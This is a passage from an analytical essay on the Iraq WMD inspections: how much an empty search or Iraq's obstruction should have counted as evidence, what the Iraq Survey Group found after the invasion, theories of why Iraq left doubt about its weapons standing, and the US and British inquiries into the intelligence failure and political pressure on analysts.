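An official who assumes that any weapons would be perfectly hidden cannot learn anything from inspections, however long they last. Even a reported discovery would not be evidence of weapons, because under that assumption inspectors are just as likely to report one by mistake in a country without weapons. Anyone who would treat a discovery as strong evidence of a weapons programme therefore has to treat an empty search as at least some evidence against it.

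The numbers are illustrative, and real rounds of inspection are not fully independent. The same teams visit similar places following similar tips, so if they miss a hiding place in the first round, they will probably miss it in the second. In the extreme case, later rounds miss everything the first round missed, so they add no evidence and the official's belief stays at 73 percent. After three real rounds, the belief should be between 21 and 73 percent.

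The chance that inspectors would miss something also depended on what Iraq was supposed to be hiding. An enrichment plant needs large buildings, electricity and thousands of machine parts, and the IAEA had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. A box of documents or a small store of bacteria could escape almost any search. The sixteen weeks of inspections should therefore have greatly reduced belief in a nuclear programme but hardly changed belief in a hidden flask of anthrax. In June 2003 Blix regretted that people, himself included, talked about weapons of mass destruction as if they were all one thing. Governments that asked only whether Iraq had "WMD" could use doubts about hidden anthrax to sustain the more frightening claim of a nuclear programme.

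Perfect concealment is also hard to reconcile with the intelligence. American officials said they knew how many mobile factories Iraq had and what was inside them. If Iraq had failed to keep this secret, inspectors following up the same information should have had some chance of finding a truck, a workshop or a parking place.

### The objection from hindsight

After the invasion, many people concluded that the inspectors had been right and the intelligence agencies wrong. UNMOVIC encouraged this view when it closed in June 2007. Worsnip (2007) reported for Reuters that the commission thought that time had justified its methods and that inspections on the ground had proved better than the assessments of individual countries.

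Critics wrote in an academic journal in 2011 that people had generally come to believe inspectors had correctly verified before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, and had deterred Saddam Hussein from seeking them. They thought this view overstated what inspections can do and how much confidence governments can place in them.

The inspections did not verify that Iraq had disarmed. On 19 March 2003 Blix told the Council, with regret, that they had not brought the assurances it needed. In his final report, summarised in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), he stated that neither the inspections nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the long list of items unaccounted for. That June he said he was not surprised that American troops had found no weapons, but would not have been surprised if they had. If Iraq had kept a few dozen mustard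 shells or a freezer of bacterial cultures, the sixteen weeks of inspections would probably have produced much the same results.

The claim about deterrence is also doubtful, at least for the years just before the war. No UN weapons inspectors were working in Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002, and UNMOVIC detected no banned chemical or biological activity from that period. If Iraq held back in those years, the reason may have been sanctions, foreign surveillance or fear that inspectors would return, but it could not have been the presence of inspectors.

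Even if the critics' objection holds, by March 2003 the inspections had given governments good reason to be less sure that Iraq had banned weapons. Before the invasion, the Council had already heard that the samples matched Iraq's declarations, that inspectors had found no underground or mobile plants, that the tubes appeared to be for rockets and that the Niger documents were forgeries. None of this proved that Iraq was disarmed, and Blix never told the Council that it did. But the US agencies had stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and the inspections had found nothing to support that claim.

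## What was found after the invasion, and why Iraq had left the doubt standing

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could question Iraq's captured leaders and read their files, which UN inspectors had never been able to do. It began work in June 2003 with about 1,400 people under David Kay, who had led the search for the calutrons in 1991. Kay resigned in January 2004 and told a Senate committee, "we were all wrong". He thought Iraq was highly unlikely to have had large stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons before the war. Charles Duelfer replaced him, and the group published its main report in autumn 2004.

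The group relied heavily on interviews. Its analysts gave some former ministers written "homework" and checked the answers against captured documents. The group acknowledged the limits of this method in *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the report on Saddam Hussein's aims. Detainees feared prosecution, and many repeated what their questioners already knew or blamed people who were dead or had fled.

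### What remained of each programme

Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and the group found no concerted effort to restart it. But he tried to keep the scientists together, telling state companies to stop key people from leaving the country. According to his secretary, he told the scientists to "preserve plans in their minds". Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run the enrichment work, thought that keeping the scientists was the only step Iraq took to prepare for reviving the programme.

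The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it found no credible sign of production after that. By autumn 2004 it had recovered 53 old chemical munitions, all apparently made before the Gulf War. Iraq's claim to have no chemical weapons was therefore not literally true, but the munitions were scattered leftovers, far short of the arsenal that governments had described.

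The biological programme lasted longer. *Biological Warfare*, another part of the group's report, describes how Iraq expanded Al Hakam between 1992 and 1994, while inspectors were visiting it. Iraq installed five-cubic-metre fermenters and put up buildings for fermenters ten times as large. The group judged that Iraq gave up the programme in late 1995, when its economy was at its weakest and another discovery could have ruined its chances of sanctions relief. The group found no direct evidence of work on biological weapons after 1996, and no sign that Saddam's office discussed the subject.

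Some of the old accounting questions stayed open. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed all 25 biological missile warheads and at least 132 of the 157 bombs it had declared. That left up to 25 bombs unaccounted for, whose fragments might still be in the ground. The group also could not fully document what had happened to the bulk stocks of anthrax and other agents. Programme staff said they had destroyed these in 1991, but several months after the invasion they admitted lying to the UN about how they had moved and disposed of them. One Iraqi official had also kept seed stocks, the cultures needed to start production, until the group recovered them in 2003.

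Iraq's intelligence service had run laboratories in Baghdad that neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC knew about. Some had equipment suitable for weapons research, though the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that anyone had used it for that. The group did find that a secret team had killed people by testing poisons on them, probably until the mid-1990s. The purpose was apparently assassination. The group reported that an employee at one site said staff had moved secret documents to the director's house before a 1998 inspection, and that the laboratory had been empty since December 2002. Iraq should have declared these laboratories, so inspectors who suspected it of hiding biological work were right, even though it no longer had a biological arsenal.

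Missiles were the one area where Iraq was plainly exceeding its limits in 2003. Besides the Al Samoud 2, which UNMOVIC had already identified, the group found plans for ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, none of which had reached production.

### What Saddam intended

The group concluded that Saddam wanted to end sanctions first and then rebuild his weapons, concentrating on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, mainly because of Iran. This was an inference, since the group found no written plan for a revival and no team of planners. Former officials said they understood his wishes from long acquaintance and occasional remarks.

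The inference is plausible because Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that fear of his arsenal had kept the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. But the inference concerns what he would have done in circumstances that never arose, and much of the evidence comes from prisoners.

The Iraq Survey Group's inferences about biological weapons went beyond its findings. In its main conclusions, the group reported no direct evidence that Iraq had plans for a new programme after 1996. Yet in its account of research, it wrote that Iraq's work since 1991, including home-made growth media and the drying of a biological pesticide, suggested that Iraq aimed to resume the programme one day. It also concluded that Iraq had intended to develop smallpox as a weapon, citing an instruction from December 1990 to work on "more dangerous" viruses. But it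 called its information "fragmentary and circumstantial" and found no conclusive evidence that Iraq had any smallpox.

### Was Saddam bluffing to deter Iran?

According to the group, Iraq did not do everything possible to prove it had so little left because Saddam feared looking weak to Iran. He worried that inspections would expose Iraq's vulnerability, and believed that the UN's inability to settle how much Iraq had left made Iran hesitate.

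There is less evidence that Saddam was deliberately bluffing than the popularity of the idea suggests. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid said Saddam had not revealed that he was deceiving the world, though the group described al-Majid as evasive on most sensitive subjects. A former minister blamed Saddam's ego, but added that Saddam never talked openly about bluffing. Between 1998 and 2003, Iraqi leaders also regarded Iran as a long-term danger rather than an immediate one. Throughout those years the Iraqi government told the world that it had no banned weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a bluff.

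In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a 2023 talk based on captured records and the private papers of Iraqi scientists and UN inspectors, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer points out that inspectors had suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran. Some of them took part in the postwar investigation, so its conclusion was not fully independent of the earlier guess. Reid Pauly studied transcripts of Saddam's recorded meetings for *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on attempts to coerce Iraq, and found no new evidence of a bluff. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because Saddam was secretive even with his advisers.

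The best evidence for the theory is an account of a conversation in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons. When somebody suggested removing all doubt about this, Saddam refused because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack.

### A model of deterrence by doubt

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, cite that conversation and use game theory to work out when such a policy makes sense. In their model, a big power faces a small state that starts without advanced weapons. Leaving aside an opening exchange of messages, events run in this order:

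1. The small state secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail.
2. It learns whether the programme worked and decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes.
3. The big power decides whether to attack.

The small state does not know how aggressive the big power is. A "dove" never wants to attack, a "hawk" always does, and an "opportunist" wants to attack only if the small state is unarmed. These invented numbers show what each outcome is worth to an opportunist:

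| | Small state armed | Small state unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | −8 | 2 |
| Big power holds back | −2 | 0 |

An opportunist that knows the state is unarmed will attack, since 2 is better than 0. If it knows the state is armed it will hold back, since −2 is better than −8. Now suppose that it does not know, and puts the probability of weapons at *p*:

value of attacking = 2 − 10*p*

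value of holding back = −2*p*

The opportunist does better by holding back whenever *p* is above 0.25. An unarmed state can therefore protect itself from this opportunist by letting it believe there is a more than 25 percent chance that the state is armed.

An armed state may also prefer to keep inspectors out, because the big power might take a display of weapons as a sign that the state is reckless and could pass them to terrorists. If the big power valued leaving such a state alone at −12 instead of −2, it would attack. So armed and unarmed states both refuse inspections, and the big power can't tell from a refusal whether a state has weapons.

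This is only one of the model's equilibria, outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. In another, armed states admit inspectors to show their weapons and unarmed states refuse, so a refusal shows that a state is unarmed. The meaning of a refusal therefore depends on how armed and unarmed states are expected to behave.

The model also has a surprising implication for inspections. Under full ambiguity, nobody can see the weapons, so they help an ordinary state only if somebody attacks it. It will pay for a programme only if:

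chance of attack × chance the programme works × value of the weapons in war > cost

If a weapons programme costs 1, works half the time and produces weapons worth 5 in a war, it is worth funding only when the chance of attack is above 40 percent. Inspections that reveal everything remove the protection an unarmed state gets from doubt about its weapons, which gives it a stronger reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that under some conditions, ambiguity leads to fewer weapons and leaves both sides better off. This does not hold when weapons are so expensive that the state would stay unarmed even if inspections revealed everything, or so cheap that it would build them anyway.

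The model shows how a state without weapons could have a rational motive for keeping inspectors out, but it leaves out much of what happened in Iraq. In the model, inspectors can prove that a state is unarmed, whereas Iraq had destroyed the records that might have helped it do so. The small state loses nothing by refusing inspectors unless the big power attacks, while Iraq was losing oil revenue to sanctions. The model also treats the small state as a single decision-maker with only one rival to deter. Iraq faced at least two, and any doubt that deterred Iran also alarmed the United States.

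In 2003 the American government gave suspected weapons as a reason to attack, whereas the same suspicion deters the opportunist. Baliga and Sjöström mention a power that attacks for this reason as a possible extension of their model. Suppose that attacking is worth −1 to this power if the state is unarmed and −1.5 if it is armed, and that holding back is still worth 0 if the state is unarmed and −2 if it is armed. The power will then attack once it is more than two-thirds sure that the weapons exist.

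### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer's explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) depends less on what Saddam wanted his enemies to believe. She argues that Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal when revealing more made sanctions relief unlikely and continued denial also prevented it. Their difficulty controlling their own officials made the problem worse.

The dilemma began in April 1991, when Hussein Kamel overruled Iraq's weapons scientists and decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. The scientists had recommended telling the UN everything, because they did not think they could hide huge programmes with thousands of employees. That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed its other undeclared weapons. Officials later explained that, after the discovery of the calutrons, they had feared an attack if they admitted to more.

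From then on, every truthful admission also proved that an earlier declaration was false. Gudrun Harrer's book on the inspections, quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), gives the example of a filament-winding machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. Admitting to it would only have made them ask what else was missing. Jafar recalled that "one cover-up led to another".

The leadership argued about this in 1995, when UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its purchases of growth medium. *Saddam Hussein Meeting with the Revolutionary Council* (1995), a Wilson Center transcript of a meeting on 2 May, records a speaker who appears to be Tariq Aziz telling his colleagues that "we did actually produce biological weapons" and that UNSCOM's conclusion is correct. He also sees why nobody believes the official excuse that Iraq bought 37 tons of medium by mistake, since Iraq could not make that claim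 while presenting itself as efficient enough to build a large weapons programme almost unaided.

Aziz wanted to admit the biological weapons programme. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons among the figures in its chemical declarations, so an admission would reopen every file and sanctions would never end. In July 1995 Iraq therefore admitted producing biological agents but not filling bombs and warheads with them. This partial admission was meant to keep the other files closed, but it was hard to believe because a state has little reason to make thousands of litres of anthrax and leave it in tanks.

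Kamel's fear was justified. Pauly quotes a 2004 CIA review that called the handover of the documents at Kamel's farm a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time, the handover convinced Western governments that Iraq was skilled at deception and told the truth only when caught.

Iraq also had crimes to hide that had little to do with its remaining weapons. It had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and officials worried among themselves about trials like those of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. The leadership also did not want to implicate the security services, which had carried out much of the secret destruction of weapons in 1991. A full account of how the weapons disappeared would have had to name the people involved.

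### Orders that officials did not follow

Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. Braut-Hegghammer found that senior officials spent hours pleading with their staff to believe the order was genuine. In early 2003 Husam Amin, who ran Iraq's dealings with the inspectors, had to do the same, and only some of his staff obeyed. Elsewhere, people had hidden designs at home, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the government to fall.

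Iraq's leaders were not sure of the facts either. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said there were no weapons. At a meeting in late 1998 he told them he was afraid they might think Iraq still had some, and insisted, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Saddam and his ministers also repeatedly asked for confirmation that no programmes were active. Braut-Hegghammer acknowledges that this could show an interest in reviving them, but thinks it more likely that the leaders could not keep track of their own scientists. When some scientists proposed new weapons work after 1998, they were told not to proceed because UN resolutions forbade it. Iraq could have refused because it had given up its weapons or because it was waiting for sanctions to end.

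Even Iraq's attempts to avoid trouble looked like concealment. Before the inspections of 2002, Iraqi officials received orders never to mention nerve gas in their communications. Iraq had none, and the orders were meant to prevent a careless remark from being used against it. Foreigners who learned of such precautions took them as a sign that Iraq was cleaning up evidence. Officials also cut historical details from the December 2002 declaration because they feared anything ambiguous would strengthen the case for war. They may have cut the table of growth-medium imports that Blix found missing for the same reason, though they could equally have been trying to hide anthrax production.

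Braut-Hegghammer's strongest evidence comes from early 2002, when Iraq considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Officials wrote to each other that they could not, because publication would break non-proliferation treaties, expose former suppliers and reveal military secrets about missiles. She found no one objecting that it would expose an active programme. Because the correspondence was internal, the officials had less reason to lie than a prisoner or a diplomat would, although an official who knew of a secret programme might not have put it in writing.

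### Sanctions that seemed permanent

Pauly thinks the cheater's dilemma puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his view, the United States also failed to convince Iraq that honesty would be rewarded. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will stop the punishment, and he calls the difficulty of making this believable the "assurance dilemma".

The recordings support him. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up all his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. The complaint was hardly fair, since Iraq was still lying about its programmes, but he seems to have believed it. American policy later gave him better grounds for complaint. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to seek the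 removal of Saddam's government. Rolf Ekéus later concluded that lifting sanctions had been politically impossible for American leaders.

Suspicion also made Iraq discount friendlier signals. Three weeks after Kamel fled, an Iraqi intelligence committee reviewed American hints that sanctions might ease and dismissed them as cover for a plot to overthrow Saddam, according to the Wilson Center's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service on the Defection* (1995).

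By 1998 Saddam was telling his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq was also in a better position to refuse inspectors, because the UN's oil-for-food programme, which from late 1996 let it sell oil to buy civilian goods, had rescued its economy. The Iraq Survey Group judged that by the end of 1999 sanctions were close to collapsing in practice.

The belief that sanctions were permanent explains Iraq's break with the inspectors in 1998 well, but not its lies in early 1991, when Iraqi leaders expected inspections and sanctions to end quickly. The fear of admitting past deception fits the years from mid-1991 to 1995 better, and the recordings and correspondence support it more directly than they support the idea that Iraq was bluffing Iran. Pauly concedes that his theory cannot explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002. The obvious reason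 is the threat of invasion, but by February 2003 even that no longer gave Iraq a reason to cooperate, and one Iraqi official told Blix that war was coming whatever either of them did.

### How much obstruction proves

Before the war, governments treated Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons. As with the aluminium tubes, the strength of this evidence depended on how well the innocent explanation also accounted for the obstruction.

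Suppose that a state with banned weapons would obstruct inspectors 95 percent of the time. If a state without them would do so only 10 percent of the time, obstruction is strong evidence. An observer who started with even odds should become about 90 percent sure that the weapons exist:

0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, or odds of 9.5 to 1

But a state without weapons may have assassination laboratories, a leader in fear of his life, a record of false declarations and officials who ignore orders. If such a state would obstruct inspectors 80 percent of the time, the same behaviour should move the observer only from 50 to about 54 percent:

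0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19, or odds of 1.19 to 1

The figures are invented, but Iraq after 1995 was much closer to the second case. Its obstruction breached the Security Council's resolutions but was weak evidence that it had weapons. Inspectors could have made continued obstruction stronger evidence by removing some of the innocent reasons for it, for example by protecting secrets unrelated to weapons or by promising not to punish late admissions.

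## Why the intelligence agencies were wrong: the inquiries and their critics

Once it was clear that Iraq had no stockpiles, the American and British governments had to explain why their intelligence agencies had been so sure that it did. Four official inquiries examined the question between 2004 and 2016.

| Inquiry | What it could examine | Main conclusion on the intelligence | What it left out |
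|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate Intelligence Committee, July 2004 | Thousands of intelligence records and over 200 witnesses | Most main judgements in the October 2002 estimate went beyond the evidence | How leaders used the intelligence, which it postponed |
| Butler Review, July 2004 | Secret British intelligence | Britain relied too much on doubtful informants, and its public dossier omitted warnings | The reasons for going to war |
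| WMD Commission, March 2005 | Every document the US agencies had used, and some of the president's daily briefs | The agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements | How leaders used the intelligence |
| Iraq Inquiry, July 2016 | British government papers, including Blair's notes to Bush | Ministers presented the threat with unjustified certainty | Whether the war was legal |

The Senate committee's nine Republicans and eight Democrats approved their report unanimously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. Agreement was probably easier because they had put off the most divisive subject, leaders' public statements about Iraq. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) compared the prewar assessments with what investigators had found. The committee did not report on the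 leaders' statements until June 2008. It concluded that intelligence supported most of what leaders had said about Iraq's weapons, although they had left out the agencies' doubts and disagreements. It also found that intelligence did not support the suggestion that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

President Bush himself appointed the WMD Commission. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) states that the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the assessments they received. The commission also took no testimony under oath and did not try to blame individuals. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* accused it of ignoring the key issue of whether Bush and his aides had misrepresented the flawed intelligence.

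In Britain, Lord Hutton, a judge, investigated the 2003 death of David Kelly, the scientist who had led the first biological inspection in Iraq. According to the later Iraq Inquiry, Hutton declined to consider whether the intelligence was strong enough to justify war because he thought the question lay outside his terms of reference. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, then had just under six months to review the intelligence. He acknowledged in *Statement by Lord Butler* that many people had criticised his terms of reference for leaving out the reasons for war. The Iraq Inquiry, under Sir John Chilcot, could examine British decisions as a whole, but it reported thirteen years after the invasion. It found that the government had based its policy on flawed intelligence that nobody had challenged.

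### How a suspicion became a certainty

The WMD Commission gave the most detailed account of how the errors arose. Analysts started from Iraq's history of making, using and hiding weapons, which the commission thought was a reasonable basis for suspecting that Iraq still had some. But analysts gradually stopped treating this as a hypothesis and began to demand proof that Iraq had disarmed. CIA nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable informant could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. They had no such informant, so the evidence they had could not have changed their minds.

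Analysts also built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, which the commission called "layering". In spring 2002, satellite images showed trucks at Iraqi munitions depots, and analysts thought they were moving chemical weapons. From this they concluded that Iraq had added to its stockpile during the past year. A review after the war found that the activity had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The United States had also more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites from 2001 through 2002, and had started photographing depots it had not regularly covered before. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, so they may have seen some of the "increased activity" only because they had more photographs.

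Invented figures show how layering inflates confidence. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the trucks carry chemical weapons and, if they do, a 70 percent chance that Iraq made the weapons recently. The chance that the trucks carry recently made weapons is then:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

An analyst who treats the first judgement as settled will report 70 percent.

Layering also spread errors from one type of weapon to another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had little left of its chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports of germ factories on trucks changed their minds, because they assumed that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

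When evidence was missing, analysts tended to assume that Iraq had hidden it well. Between June 2000 and January 2003, American technical sensors, which look for physical signs of weapons work, produced more than 1,000 reports on Iraq, none of which gave a definitive indication of such work. Analysts made little use of the reports, partly because they did not understand the methods and partly because they discounted anything that contradicted the prevailing view.

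Warnings then reached readers late in the text or not at all. The October 2002 estimate stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before it acknowledged, on page 13, that the agencies knew even less about the programme than they had before the Gulf War. The White House had asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, months before anyone began the secret estimate. Officials worked on the two papers separately, and when they tried to make them match, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the public paper's main judgements.

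The British dossier of September 2002 had the same fault. RFE/RL reported that Butler criticised it for omitting the intelligence committee's warnings about the limits of its information. He also thought the government should have left out the prominent claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes. The claim referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but Blair did not say so, and many readers took it to mean that Iraq could strike much further away.

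### Jervis's dissent

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who had studied the failure for the US government, thought that most accounts drew the wrong lesson from it. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis 2010) distinguishes two meanings of failure. An estimate can turn out to be false, or analysts can do worse than anyone should expect with the information they have. The Iraq estimate was false, and Jervis argues that critics inferred from this that the analysts' methods must have been bad.

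He agrees that the analysts made significant errors. They were too certain and never seriously considered other explanations for Iraq's behaviour. But he thinks that correcting these errors would mainly have lowered the analysts' confidence. In his view, the evidence was good enough to find against Saddam Hussein in a civil suit, where the more probable account wins, but not to convict him in a criminal trial.

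Jervis points out that before the war nobody proposed anything close to what we now think happened, not even opponents of the war or analysts in the Arab world. Anyone who did would have had to argue that Saddam had got rid of his weapons but was still risking his rule, and his life, by obstructing inspectors. Jervis doubts that people would have believed this, and does not think it fitted the available evidence any better than the prevailing view. He does blame analysts for not noticing that Saddam's behaviour was close to suicidal whether or not he had weapons. Asking why might have led them to question their assumptions.

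Jervis also rejects one of the Senate committee's main explanations, which the Iraq Inquiry summarises as a collective presumption, or "group think". In psychology, groupthink happens in small, close-knit groups whose members avoid disagreeing with each other. The Iraq analysts often worked alone or in large groups with changing members, and they argued sharply over the aluminium tubes. Jervis suspects that analysts agree with each other just as often when they are right, which an inquiry that studies only failures cannot check.

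The WMD Commission accepted part of this argument. It thought an estimate based openly on Iraq's past conduct would have been "far more defensible", though still wrong. But it believed the agencies could have come much closer to the truth.

Jervis is probably right about chemical and biological weapons. Careful analysts could have written that Iraq had probably kept some old weapons and that there was little good evidence of new production. They would have had no strong grounds for saying that everything was gone.

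His argument is weaker for the nuclear programme, where better reasoning could have changed the conclusion itself. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency told the commission that without the tubes they would not have judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The Energy Department thought the tubes were for rockets but considered the other evidence sufficient. They therefore supported the same conclusion for incompatible reasons:

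| | Are the tubes for centrifuges? | Is the other evidence enough? | Is Iraq rebuilding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| Centrifuge specialists' view of the tubes, CIA's view of the rest | No | No | Not shown |

The last row is close to what the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded. Jervis replies, correctly, that even the bureau found only that the evidence was insufficient, not that Iraq had stopped. But saying that the evidence was insufficient would still have been different from concluding that Iraq was rebuilding.

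Jervis thinks that Bush would have gone to war even if the estimate had been more cautious, because no honest estimate could have ruled out the weapons. But he doubts that Powell, many Democrats and many Labour members of parliament would have supported the war if they had been better informed.

### Did political pressure shape the judgements?

The WMD Commission questioned the analysts closely, and all of them denied that political pressure had changed their judgements. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization had interviewed analysts in November 2003 and also concluded that it had not.

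Paul Pillar, formerly the agencies' senior analyst for the Near East and South Asia, thought such interviews could not settle the matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, the transcript of a 2006 discussion, he says the American inquiries had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms. He thought the pressure was usually subtler. Policymakers kept asking questions that would help them make a case for war, which influenced how analysts spent their time. Drafts that suited the administration also passed review more easily than others.

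The commission also noted that analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. The commission blamed poor management, whereas Pillar thought managers wanted to avoid giving policymakers unwelcome assessments. A staff survey from April 2004 slightly supports the commission's explanation. In the weapons centre, 17 percent of analysts said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's whole analytical branch. The problem was therefore not limited to work on Iraq, although a survey taken a year after the invasion is weak evidence of the mood beforehand.

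Pillar thought that without this pressure the agencies' judgements about the weapons would have differed in wording, emphasis and caveats, but not fundamentally. His view is therefore closer to Jervis's than their public disagreement suggests.

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, goes further in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), arguing that leaders who commit themselves to a controversial policy have a strong incentive to press intelligence agencies for public support. Secret information is unusually persuasive because the public cannot check it and assumes that the agencies know more than anyone else. British officials understood this. A member of Blair's press staff suggested issuing the dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, to make it more interesting to the media. Rovner quotes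 the staff member in *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank.

Rovner's main evidence is timing. Until mid-2002, he writes, analysts in both countries suspected that Iraq had kept a small quantity of weapons but admitted how little they knew. Their estimates became more alarming once leaders began seeking public support. No earlier American estimate had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons, but the October 2002 estimate put it at 100 to 500. According to Rovner, the higher limit came from the size of the stockpile before the Gulf War, not from new information.

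Political pressure cannot explain why the agencies first came to believe that Iraq was pursuing banned weapons. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on Iraq in the Clinton administration, points out in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that they already believed this in the late 1990s. He adds that President Clinton was then trying to broker peace between Israel and the Palestinians and hardly wanted to hear that the threat from Iraq was growing. This does not undermine Rovner's argument, because he is explaining why estimates hardened in 2002, not where the suspicion came from.

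Jervis also argues, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, that as far as anyone can tell, every intelligence service reached similar conclusions, even in countries that opposed the war. That counts against American pressure as the main cause. But the services did not reach their conclusions independently. The WMD Commission found that they had shared reports, and even analysis, without revealing their sources. Germany opposed the war, but its service had supplied Curveball's reports. Sharing could also have spread exaggerated American conclusions to services whose governments did not want exaggeration.

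The claims about al-Qaeda are a better comparison. The White House wanted evidence of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda at least as much as evidence of weapons. Pillar says the agencies never judged that anything close to an alliance existed, and he calls the issue "manufactured". Analysts could therefore resist pressure when they disagreed with their leaders. On weapons, they already believed most of what the leaders wanted to hear, so a little pressure could have been enough to sway them.

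The analysts' denials are weak evidence on this point, because people often cannot tell what has influenced them. Jervis acknowledges this and gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, where estimates of German strength shifted after government policy did, without explicit pressure. Similarly, according to the British Academy, Hutton thought that suggestions from the prime minister's staff about the dossier may have "subconsciously influenced" John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee.

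There were other reasons for estimates to harden in 2002. Analysts had new images of trucks at depots, and the agencies wrote the October estimate in about three weeks instead of several months. Many analysts assumed the worst because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concluded that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

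Rovner's argument is most convincing for early 2003, when the agencies failed to reconsider their conclusions. They had already published them, so revising them would have meant publicly admitting error. He finds no sign that the inspectors' reports affected the agencies' analysis. He also describes a CIA officer who asked for a meeting about information from Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, who had reportedly said through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile germ factories. The officer was refused and told, "It's about regime change." But Jervis notes that accounts of what Sabri said conflict, and that senior intelligence officials took reports apparently from him as powerful confirmation that Iraq had weapons. They may have dismissed the officer's request because they thought Sabri supported their view.

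The CIA was slow to correct itself even after the invasion. An analyst who argued in late 2003 that Curveball had invented his story told the commission that his office director accused him of "making waves" and that he later had to leave the weapons centre. Another analyst, who wanted to reassess Iraq's chemical programme, also had to leave. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) treats these cases as evidence against the commission's conclusions. Both cases show that managers punished dissent, but they happened after the war began, so they cannot show that politicians altered the prewar estimates.

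### What changed afterwards

In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the American agencies, and required the agencies to set up ways of testing alternative explanations. In March 2005 the WMD Commission made 74 recommendations. It wanted groups of analysts whose job was to challenge accepted views, and insisted that they sometimes argue that a threat was smaller than people thought.

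Several changes dealt with informants. Before the war, analysts reading several CIA reports usually could not tell whether they all came from the same person. Descriptions of sources were also uninformative. The CIA had described Joseph Wilson, the former ambassador it sent to Niger, as "a contact with excellent access who does not have an established reporting record". It introduced fuller descriptions in September 2004. Agencies that supply informants' reports for a national estimate must now check that the informants are reliable, and the agencies' staff take part in drafting the estimate from the start.

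The inquiries also criticised the language of estimates. Butler found that readers of British assessments saw a difference between "likely" and "probable", although the analysts used the words interchangeably. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued common standards for all American agencies, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. A 2015 revision attached numbers to words, so that "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Analysts must state this probability separately from their confidence in the evidence, because a probable judgement can rest on thin evidence.

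Some of these rules would have helped in 2002, for instance by showing readers how much of the case for germ trucks came from one man, Curveball. But sharing information would not have been enough, since CIA analysts knew about some of the problems with him and still believed him. The commission noted that before the September 11 attacks the agencies had failed to put together what each knew, whereas on Iraq most analysts already agreed.

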